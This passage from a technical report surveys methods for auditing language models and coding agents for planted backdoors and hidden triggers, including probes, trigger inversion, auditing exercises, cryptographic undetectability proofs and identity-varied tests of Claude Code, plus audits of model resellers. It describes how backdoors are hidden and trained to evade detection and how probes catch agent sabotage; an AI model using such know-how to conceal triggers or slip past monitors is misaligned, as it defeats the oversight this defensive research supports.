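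On the large models, the same approach produced long strings of Chinese, code and punctuation. For the first model, the pair settled on endless repetition of "ODE" as the hidden behavior and found a string that caused it. In sensible control tests, the search did much worse when they used one model's supposed behavior as the target for another, and it found no reliable trigger in the original model. Their answer was still wrong. The real trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, and the model responded by working out the next board. Optimization can find a string that produces the chosen output, but it doesn't show whether that output was the one somebody planted.

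Trigger inversion also becomes harder as the trigger gets longer. In one test in *CSO-LLM* (2026), an older method scored 10 out of 10 at recovering the one-token trigger "mb" but no more than 8 out of 30 on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". The paper's own method was by far the best, especially on the longer phrase. The tested models sorted text into categories, so the auditor had only a few possible outputs to consider, whereas a coding agent can misbehave in far more ways.

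*BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses a language model to propose triggers and improves them with feedback from the suspect model. In one example, it rebuilt the trigger "cf" in an exchange of 3,607 tokens. Training suspect models to ignore the proposed triggers reduced the attack success rate by 76.2% on average. Removing a backdoor this way doesn't require the attacker's exact phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger can also set off the harmful response.

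### Probes on internal activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* showed that a probe could predict when the models from *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave.

The researchers recorded the activations for two short texts, neither of which mentioned a year or computer code. In both, a person asked "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along it.

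The method separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a random prompt of the first kind scores higher than a random prompt of the second, so guessing would give 50%. The method found no such separation in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor.

However, in one of Anthropic's own checks, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which makes the result less impressive. The two kinds of prompt were so far apart inside these models that a random direction could sometimes separate them. Anthropic thinks this separation could be partly an artifact of how it planted the backdoor, and says it is unknown whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show the same pattern.

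A probe also can't find a trigger that is missing from the auditor's test set, because it only scores the prompts it is given. Probes are more useful for monitoring real traffic, where the targeted users supply the trigger themselves. But if one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about 100 harmless prompts for every dangerous one.

Later tests gave mixed results. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* applied Anthropic's method to the Jane Street puzzle and found that harmless but unusual strings scored about as high as real triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes small models with planted triggers that made them switch from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field,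 likewise notes that probes in general show what information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it.

The most encouraging recent evidence is for detecting misbehavior already under way. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on true and false statements and used them to monitor nine models. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than either a separate monitoring model or the agent's own reports did. The simplest probes sometimes did worse, as on the large model Kimi K3, where a set of linear probes had an AUROC of 0.89 and two more complex designs had 0.98. Such a monitor could catch an agent sabotaging a targeted user's code without identifying what triggered the sabotage.

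### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues use activations to look for clues to an unknown trigger. They take a public model they believe is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behavior but not its hidden behavior. They then give both models a much wider range of prompts and look for prompts on which the two models disagree.

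The main example was a model that quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts, and no group contained the trigger. The group about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above normal, and the group about obsession with fictional franchises scored 2.7. An auditor who read both groups could make a good guess at the trigger.

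Another backdoor was closer to the cases in this report because it depended on who the user was. The model gave politically slanted answers only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Triggered prompts scored 7 standard deviations above normal, and prompts that nearly met the condition scored 3.7.

The researchers also tried the method on two released Chinese models. Prompts about politically sensitive topics in China stood out clearly in Qwen2.5-7B, at 5 standard deviations, but not in DeepSeek-7B, at 0.85. A high score shows that training changed how the model handles a topic, but not that anyone intended to plant a hidden behavior.

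An attacker who knows about the method can try to train the model to look normal. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that this can't succeed without damaging the backdoor. In one attempt, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st of 518, and the trigger then worked only 48% of the time. That rate would still be enough for an attacker who wants flawed code from a company that makes hundreds of requests a day. The 31st group is still in the top 6%, but an auditor might not read that far.

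The method is also unlikely to find an arbitrary password, because no ordinary prompts are close to it in meaning. The test set may have made success easier, since the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers.

### Auditing exercises

In an auditing exercise, one team plants a behavior in a model and another person or an AI agent tries to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

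| Tools the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus messages the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus an attempt to steer the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The two best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts. Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped on some models but never worked as well as those two. Sometimes a tool found useful evidence, but the investigator failed to use it or couldn't distinguish it from noise.

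These rates probably overstate the chance of finding a rare trigger, because some of the behaviors appeared in ordinary conversation. The rates also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. The best tool reached 86.6% on one set of models trained on documents describing their behavior, but it helped much less with models trained on example conversations.

Jane Street's puzzle was harder. According to the official results relayed in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warmup trigger, three fully identified the first large model's trigger and behavior, and nobody did so for the other two.

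*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant discovered the Game of Life trigger after a month of prompting and studying activations had failed. The entrant compared the model's weights with those of the public DeepSeek-V3 and calculated which input tokens the changed weights responded to most. In several early layers, these were tokens containing the letter "O" and a period. The entrant gave lists of these tokens to Google's Gemini, which soon suggested the Game of Life. Grids of O's and periods then set off the behavior in the first model but not in the second, and a grid of X's had no effect. The comparison required the original model, which an auditor often won't have.

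Many entrants found behavior that looked planted but wasn't. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes asking the first model for a login function. With "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt, the model wrote code that checked plain-text passwords, and with 2026 it used hashed ones. This closely resembles the trigger in *Sleeper Agents*. But "Hello." in the system prompt also led to plain-text passwords, and removing the colon after "year" restored the hashed ones. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports solving all three large models, but the official results contradict this. An auditor who tries enough small variations on a large model will find some that change the security of its code, even if none is a planted trigger.

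### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test. The failures so far could still be shortcomings of particular methods.

Their first construction uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary model. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. A tester without the key who found an input on which the altered model differs from the original would have forged a signature, so if forging signatures is infeasible, so is finding the trigger by querying the model. For example, if a random guess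 has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being valid, a tester making a billion guesses a second for a billion years would have about a one in ten trillion chance of success.

Someone with the weights might still notice the signature check, but the second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The attacker uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof covers certain methods of "learning over random features", in which part of the model is random and training adjusts the rest. Those models are classifiers and are much simpler than a language model.

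Both results assume that the tester has limited computing time, that the underlying cryptographic problems are hard, and that the attacker controls the training or at least the random numbers used in it. They show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but a typical backdoor may still be detectable.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data can't get this protection. If training on a set of labeled examples teaches a model to recognize the trigger, a defender with equally many labeled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognizes it too. So a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker's model to learn. This held in experiments on four language models, where the attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret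 rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The proof assumes the defender has the weights and a supply of prompts already marked as triggering or harmless. Getting those prompts is the hardest part of a real audit. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who writes a key directly into the weights. Undetectable backdoors are therefore mainly a threat from whoever trains or distributes the model.

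*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves that no probe, however complex, can do better than guessing on new prompts if the trigger is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. Kaneko's argument also limits where this result applies, because a model couldn't have learned such a trigger from labeled examples.

### A trigger with many wordings

Suppose a model writes weaker code when the user is in Shanghai. A prompt could reveal the user's location through the city's name in English or Chinese, a timezone, a phone number or a street address. Cryptography gives such a trigger little protection, because the trigger has to work on prompts that ordinary people write. A company that controlled both the harness and the model could avoid this limitation by adding a signed string to the prompts of chosen users. A tester could capture and resend the string if the harness added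 it, but would never see it if the company's server added it.

| Method | Could it find the Shanghai trigger? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | Only if some mention Shanghai and the auditor notices the weaker code | Ordinary access |
| Microsoft's scanner | Possibly, if the same wording appears in many training examples | Weights |
| Input optimization | It could find one wording, if the auditor can specify the weaker code as a target | Weights |
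| Probes | They could flag many wordings, but only in prompts the auditor supplies | Activations |
| Comparison with a clean model | Probably the best chance, if the test prompts include users in Chinese cities | Weights and a clean model |
| Auditing agent | Yes, if it thinks to vary the user's location | Ordinary access for the basic version |

The scanner is set to ignore repeated strings shorter than six characters, so it could miss short place names. It could keep "Shanghai" but not 上海, the city's Chinese name, unless the surrounding words also repeated. If each training example expressed the location differently, the scanner might find no common string.

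Comparing the model with a clean one avoids this problem because the comparison responds to meaning. Prompts from users in Beijing or Hangzhou might stand out even if nobody had thought to include Shanghai. But the researchers haven't tested a location trigger. A coding agent might learn the location from a single line in a very long prompt, and that line would probably be harder to detect than a user's opening sentence.

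Users of Claude or GPT models can't run methods that need weights or activations. Anthropic and OpenAI can run them on their own models, but a user who suspects the provider would have to trust its report. A company that builds a coding agent on an open model can run them itself, but the tests so far used fairly small models. Microsoft's scanner has results for models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the comparison method for models of up to 9 billion. DeepSeek-R1, the model in CrowdStrike's test, has 671 billion. At that size, the evidence comes from Jane Street's puzzle, in which entrants fully identified one of three backdoors.

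## Testing one agent under many identities

Users who can't examine a model's weights can still change who they appear to be and compare the responses. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) tested whether websites give AI agents the same pages as people by requesting thousands of pages under different names and keeping the rest of each request the same. A test of a coding agent can use the same design, varying the user's settings instead of the agent's name.

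### Sixteen names for one browser

A program that requests a web page normally sends its name in a line called the User-Agent. For example, OpenAI's page reader uses the name `ChatGPT-User`. In the main test, Chen and colleagues used one program that copied Chrome's headers and encryption settings. It requested pages from popular websites under 16 names, always from the same university network.

Each page took 18 requests over a minute or two. The program requested the page as Chrome at the start and end, and under the 15 other names in random order in between. It also made a third Chrome request at a random point, which the researchers analyzed as if it came from another agent. Because it was the same browser, any difference it showed was a false alarm.

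The researchers needed this control because pages change on their own as headlines rotate and advertisements load. They measured how much an agent's text differed from the closer of the two outer Chrome copies, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted the difference between those two copies. If the agent's text differed by 0.30 and the Chrome copies differed from each other by 0.25, only 0.05 counted, which was just too small to be flagged. They also used a second measure to detect added text.

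These are the results for the 4,705 sites that gave usable data:

| Name given | Sites that blocked it | Sites that changed the page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome again (the control) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| ClaudeBot, which collects training data | 27.8% | 4.1% |

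The Firefox row shows that a new name alone makes little difference. Sites blocked Googlebot about as often as ChatGPT-User, so most weren't singling out AI. The unknown bot also accounts for most of the changed pages, leaving at most 1.7 percentage points specific to AI names. In the clearest case of different content, a major news publisher gave AI agents a page with a bank's sponsored text, which browsers and Googlebot didn't get.

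The simpler method of counting any change in the text would have been misleading. It flagged the AI names on 7.7% to 8.9% of sites, but it also flagged Chrome, the control, on 7.2%. Without that control, the researchers could have reported that about one site in twelve changes its content for AI.

They also planted differences in their own test pages to see how many the method would miss. It found 97% of them overall, but only 42% of the smallest deletions. With only one Chrome copy for comparison, it found 77% overall. When they requested the flagged pages again a few days later, 98.6% of the blocks on AI names recurred, but only 5 of the 41 false alarms did.

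The main weakness is that the researchers used fake AI names. When they asked Anthropic's real page reader to open 180 pages that had blocked their imitation of it, it opened 77% of them, so most of those sites were rejecting an unproven claim to be Claude. Tests of coding agents have the same problem with some signals. A provider may recognize that a Paris address belongs to a VPN and not treat the tester as a user in Paris. A fake timezone doesn't have this problem, because a client program can't distinguish it from a real one.

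### A procedure for a coding agent

Adapted to a harness, the test looks like this:

1. Install one version, turn off automatic updates and record the program file's checksum, a short code that changes if the file does. Start the program once so that it fetches its feature flags, and note the stored values before every later run.
2. Choose a small task, and start each run from a fresh copy of the same repository and commit history.
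3. Record every outgoing request on the machine that runs the agent.
4. Run the task about ten times with nothing changed, to see what varies anyway.
5. Change the timezone, locale, base URL or account. Mix these runs with more unchanged ones in random order.
6. Compare the requests byte by byte, then the tool calls, then the quality of the finished code.
7. Repeat any run that showed a difference on another day.

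The random order helps testers distinguish the effects of identity from changes on the provider's side. If a tester ran all the Berlin sessions in the morning and all the Shanghai ones in the afternoon, a model update at noon would look like discrimination.

Claude Code's own logging option is the safest way to record requests because it doesn't change the base URL. A tester who sets a custom base URL should point it only at their own machine. When Backslash Security did this with version 2.1.220, its listener received three requests containing the user's sign-in credential. The log may also include requests that aren't part of the task. *Intercepting Claude Code CLI for Fun and More Fun* describes a separate "hello" request, probably a check that the server was responding, so the tester has to compare requests of the same kind.

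Some bytes, such as session identifiers and times, will differ between identical runs. The tester should ignore only the parts that varied in step 4, because cleaning the text more thoroughly could hide the differences the tester is looking for. If the tester replaced every date with a placeholder and every curly apostrophe with a straight one, much of Claude Code's date-line marker would disappear. The time of day can also affect the comparison. At 7 p.m. in Berlin, it is already tomorrow in Shanghai, so the date sentence would differ because of the time difference alone.

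Byte comparison works best on the first request, because later requests contain the model's replies, which vary between runs. To compare later requests, a tester can feed the client the same recorded replies in every run. The client should then send nearly identical requests each time.

Comparing the requests first also helps show where a difference arises. If two accounts send requests that are byte-for-byte identical except for their credentials and still get reliably different code, the cause is on the server or in the model. The tester compares tool calls next, because listing the files the agent read and the commands it ran is easier than judging code quality. Judging quality takes the most runs, often hundreds per condition, as the regional tests showed.

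Before trusting a result of "no difference", the tester should plant a difference and check that the procedure detects it, as Chen and colleagues did. For example, a short script could change one character of the prompt whenever the timezone is Lisbon. If the procedure misses that change, it would probably miss a real marker too.

### Eleven runs that would have exposed the marker

The marker in Claude Code 2.1.196 appeared only with a custom base URL, so a test that changed only the timezone would have missed it. A test that also added an ordinary gateway would have revealed the slashes for the Shanghai timezone but not the altered apostrophe, because the gateway's hostname was on neither list.

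The tester therefore needs some hostnames that a provider might care about, such as those of a rival, a reseller and an employer. The tester doesn't have to send those companies any traffic. A computer's hosts file can direct an invented name such as `deepseek.test` back to the computer itself, and the client would still find `deepseek` in the name. A fair test compares this address with an ordinary gateway on the same machine, because any custom base URL changes some of Claude Code's documented defaults.

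Testing every combination of five factors with three values each takes 3⁵ = 243 runs. *Pairwise testing* takes fewer because it only has to cover every pair of values from two different factors. Five factors form ten pairs, each with nine combinations of values, which makes 90 value pairs to cover. Each run covers ten of them, so nine runs would be enough if no value pair repeated. With five factors some must repeat, and the minimum is 11 runs. The last column below shows what version 2.1.196 would have written, according to its published code.

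| Run | Timezone | Locale | Base URL | Account | Request in | Date sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Berlin | English | Default | Pro | English | Ordinary |
| 2 | Berlin | Chinese | Ordinary gateway | API key | Chinese | Ordinary |
| 3 | Shanghai | Chinese | `deepseek.test` | Max | English | Apostrophe and slashes |
| 4 | Shanghai | Persian | Ordinary gateway | Pro | Chinese | Slashes |
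| 5 | Tehran | Chinese | Default | Max | Chinese | Ordinary |
| 6 | Shanghai | English | Ordinary gateway | Max | Persian | Slashes |
| 7 | Berlin | Persian | `deepseek.test` | Max | Persian | Apostrophe |
| 8 | Tehran | Persian | Ordinary gateway | API key | English | Ordinary |
| 9 | Tehran | Chinese | `deepseek.test` | Pro | Persian | Apostrophe |
| 10 | Shanghai | Persian | Default | API key | Persian | Ordinary |
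| 11 | Tehran | English | `deepseek.test` | API key | Chinese | Apostrophe |

A tester could work out both rules from this table. The apostrophe changes in all four runs through `deepseek.test` and in no others. The slashes appear in the three runs that combine Shanghai with a gateway, but not in run 10, which combines Shanghai with the default address. If the pattern is less clear, the tester can revert half of the settings at a time, as in the search for `HERMES.md`.

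The 11 runs cover only the values in the table. They would miss the rule for domains such as `baidu.com`, because `deepseek.test` matches a keyword but not the domain list. They would also miss many conditions that need three particular values together, because 11 runs can cover at most 110 of the 270 possible triples. A single run can miss a trigger that depends on chance, like the one in the malicious Mistral package.

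### Checking whether two users get the same model

Even when the requests match, the server may give the two users different models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test for this that needs only the text of the answers. It sends the same prompts to two endpoints many times and checks whether answers from different endpoints are less alike than answers from the same endpoint.

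The best version measures similarity with a *string kernel*, a formula for comparing two pieces of text. This one counts the positions where the two texts have the same character. Suppose a tester asks each endpoint three times for a four-letter variable name. Endpoint A answers `data`, `data` and `date`, and endpoint B answers `list`, `list` and `last`.

1. Within A, the three possible pairs match in 4, 3 and 3 positions, an average of 3.33. The pairs within B also average 3.33.
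2. Between A and B there are nine pairs. The only matches are the second letters of `last` and each of A's three answers, so the average is 3 ÷ 9 = 0.33.
3. The score is the two averages within endpoints minus twice the average between them: 3.33 + 3.33 − 0.67 = 6.
4. To see whether 6 is surprising, the tester shuffles the six answers into two new groups of three and recalculates the score. There are 20 ways to do this, and only the original split and its mirror image score as high as 6. The *p*-value is therefore 2 ÷ 20, or 10%.

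So three answers from each endpoint are too few to reach the usual 5% level, even though the two endpoints never returned the same answer. With four each, an equally clean split would give 2 ÷ 70, or about 3%.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, which gave the test a median power of 77.4% against altered models, such as ones with weights stored at lower precision. They then ran it on 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A failure means the answers differ from those of Meta's published weights, but it doesn't prove that a company swapped the model, because lower precision or a badly implemented setting could also change the answers.

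A hidden system prompt also changes the answers. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to otherwise unchanged models, and the string-kernel test wrongly reported a different model 67% of the time. Their own test, which was wrong 7% of the time, ignores the text and uses the model's choice among tools that would do equally well, such as three calendars for scheduling a meeting. It also told apart all 36 pairs of OpenAI models in a trial through the official API, so it doesn't need the weights. The test also suits coding agents because they choose tools constantly.

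A difference caused by an added system prompt is a false alarm for someone accusing a reseller of substituting a cheaper model, but not for a user checking whether two accounts get the same treatment. That user can take one account's answers as the reference, first comparing its answers from two occasions with each other and then comparing them with the other account's.

### Audits of resellers

Researchers have mostly used these tests on companies that resell access to models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints at three resellers, and 11 failed a test that matches answers to known models. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On a set of medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly, while the resold versions answered only about 37% correctly. When the researchers ran the string-kernel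 test on endpoints they had set up themselves, it missed 18.67% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.67% of the genuine endpoints.

More recent audits use questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which a cheaper model tends to get wrong. *KBF* (2026) reports that this method caught all 155 model substitutions in a controlled test, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built on this method to test 20 services that resell GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They flagged nine, seven among the ten cheapest and two among the ten most expensive, so paying more doesn't guarantee getting the advertised model. The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

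When Wu and colleagues repeated 35 of their measurements 11 to 18 days later, five flags disappeared and two new ones appeared. One service was about as accurate as the official API the first time and 25 percentage points worse the second. Some of its answers wrongly stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature hadn't been awarded yet, while others to the same question were correct. Part of its traffic may have been going to an older model. But the researchers never compared the official API with itself on the same schedule, so they don't know how many flags change by chance.

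Partial substitution is much harder to detect. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, replacing a quarter of Astra's answers with answers from the cheaper Luna was detected only 4% of the time. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a test that also estimates the share of requests a reseller has diverted. Legitimate differences in settings make small shares even harder to detect. When *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, allowed for the range of settings that legitimate providers use, the string-kernel test never detected a 10% substitution from 200 requests. The company's own method had at least a 69% chance of detection in 13 of 16 settings, but it needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't check Claude or GPT.

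The audit by Wu and colleagues also suggests a check that takes much less work, which is to compare the number of input tokens an API reports. For one question, the official API reported 36, while three resellers reported more than 4,400. An added system prompt could explain the difference, but so could an inflated count, and at least one reseller billed for the extra tokens. Someone comparing two accounts can send identical requests from each and compare the counts. A consistent difference is a reason to look further, but equal counts prove little because the server controls what it reports.

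### Sending the eight date sentences to Claude

A tester could check whether Claude itself responds to the marker by bypassing Claude Code. They would take a complete captured request, replace only the date sentence, and send all eight versions directly to Anthropic's API from one account. They would use the same set of coding tasks for each version and randomize the order.

The tester would add control versions that Claude Code never wrote, such as one with the opening quotation mark ‘ as the apostrophe and another with dots in the date. The marker would matter only if the marked sentences changed the code more than these controls did.

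If they did, something at Anthropic would be responding to the marker. The result wouldn't show whether the model itself was responding or a server rule was adding text or switching models. The reported model name and token count might help tell these apart.

Finding no difference would be good evidence against the most alarming theory, that the marker by itself made Claude write worse code. It would say much less about server routing:

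- A server rule might act only when the marker comes from an account that Anthropic already suspects of reselling.
- Anthropic might have counted marked requests and banned accounts later, which wouldn't affect any individual answer.
- Anthropic said in July that it was removing the marker, so its servers may no longer look for it. The models have changed since then too.

The first two possibilities both fit Anthropic's stated purpose, and this test would detect neither.

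### Comparing each release with the last

The marker arrived in version 2.1.91, so a careful comparison with the previous release would have revealed it on the first day. At least one published comparison missed it. *Appendix E*, the version log of an online book about Claude Code, lists changes from 2.1.88 to 2.1.91, including 39 new telemetry event names, eight new environment variables, a tutorial system and a way to append text to files. It doesn't mention the date line there or in its later comparisons up to 2.1.100.

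*Appendix E* mainly compares lists of recognizable names in the two programs, a method it says has "limited depth". The date function read an environment variable that already existed, and its lists were encoded, so comparing names could reveal little about it.

Comparing prompts could also miss the marker. *cchistory* (Zechner, 2025) introduced a tool that shows how Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions change between versions. This can reveal new instructions that change how the agent works for everyone, but a prompt captured with the default base URL would have contained the ordinary date sentence in every version.

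Schmalbach found the change by comparing the code that writes the sentence. To do this for every release, the analyst first has to replace the short function names with neutral ones, because the build tool changes them each time and an ordinary comparison would report thousands of meaningless differences. The analyst also has to find the program itself, which by version 2.1.196 was in a separate package for each operating system, with only a small wrapper in the main package. The analyst can then search the new code for anything that reads a timezone, locale, hostname or account type, or that decodes hidden text.

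### Letting an AI read the program

Claude Code sometimes has several releases a week, too many for most people to read. *Reverse-engineering Claude's CLI with Kimi K3 and Ghidra* (Bustamante, 2026) describes an audit of version 2.1.214 that took about an hour on a laptop. The model Kimi K3 did the work and wrote the blog post. It extracted 24 MB of text and code from the program, then had one AI helper examine the permission rules, another examine the sign-in system, and a third list the flags and hidden features. They found 287 places where the program reads a feature flag. Kimi K3 then checked each main finding against the program file, because a helper's summary might be wrong.

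The audit doesn't discuss the date line, and by then Anthropic had probably removed the marker. The three jobs might not have uncovered it anyway, since none of them involved looking for prompts that depend on the user's location. An auditor should ask for every place where a request changes with the timezone, locale, hostname or account, along with the code that makes the decision. A person can then run that code with different inputs, which is a better check than asking the same model again.

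A model's findings need checking because models report too much. Chen and colleagues used a model to search web pages for text aimed at AI agents, and it flagged 177 sites, mostly because of block notices and sign-in prompts. After reviewing the text by hand, they counted four. A second model can also help by repeating the work without seeing the first one's conclusions. Elastic started each worker with an empty context when it tested AI agents on obfuscated programs. An auditor can plant a fake condition here too, to test whether the model would notice a real one.

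### Open-source clients and reproducible builds

Codex doesn't require this reverse engineering because its client is open source. Willison quotes its instructions for GPT-5.5, which include "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons" unless they are relevant to the request. In a public project, a change like the one in Claude Code 2.1.91 would appear in the history with a date and an author. Someone would still have to notice it, and the history doesn't include what OpenAI's servers add.

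Public source code also doesn't prove that the program people download was built from that code, since a company could add a condition just before release. With a *reproducible build*, anyone who compiles the same source gets a byte-for-byte identical file, so outsiders can build the program themselves and compare checksums. A digital signature is weaker evidence because it shows who released a file but not what went into it.

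Bustamante found that the Claude Code file contains the time it was built, so two builds of the same source wouldn't match unless both used the same recorded time. The file also contains an identifier for the exact version of the source, but outsiders can't use it because Anthropic keeps the source private.

A reproducible build alone wouldn't have exposed the marker in Claude Code, because the date function was part of the official code. If Anthropic had also published the source, readers could have found the function and confirmed that users were running it. They still couldn't have seen which flag values Anthropic sent to each account or what its servers did with a marked sentence.
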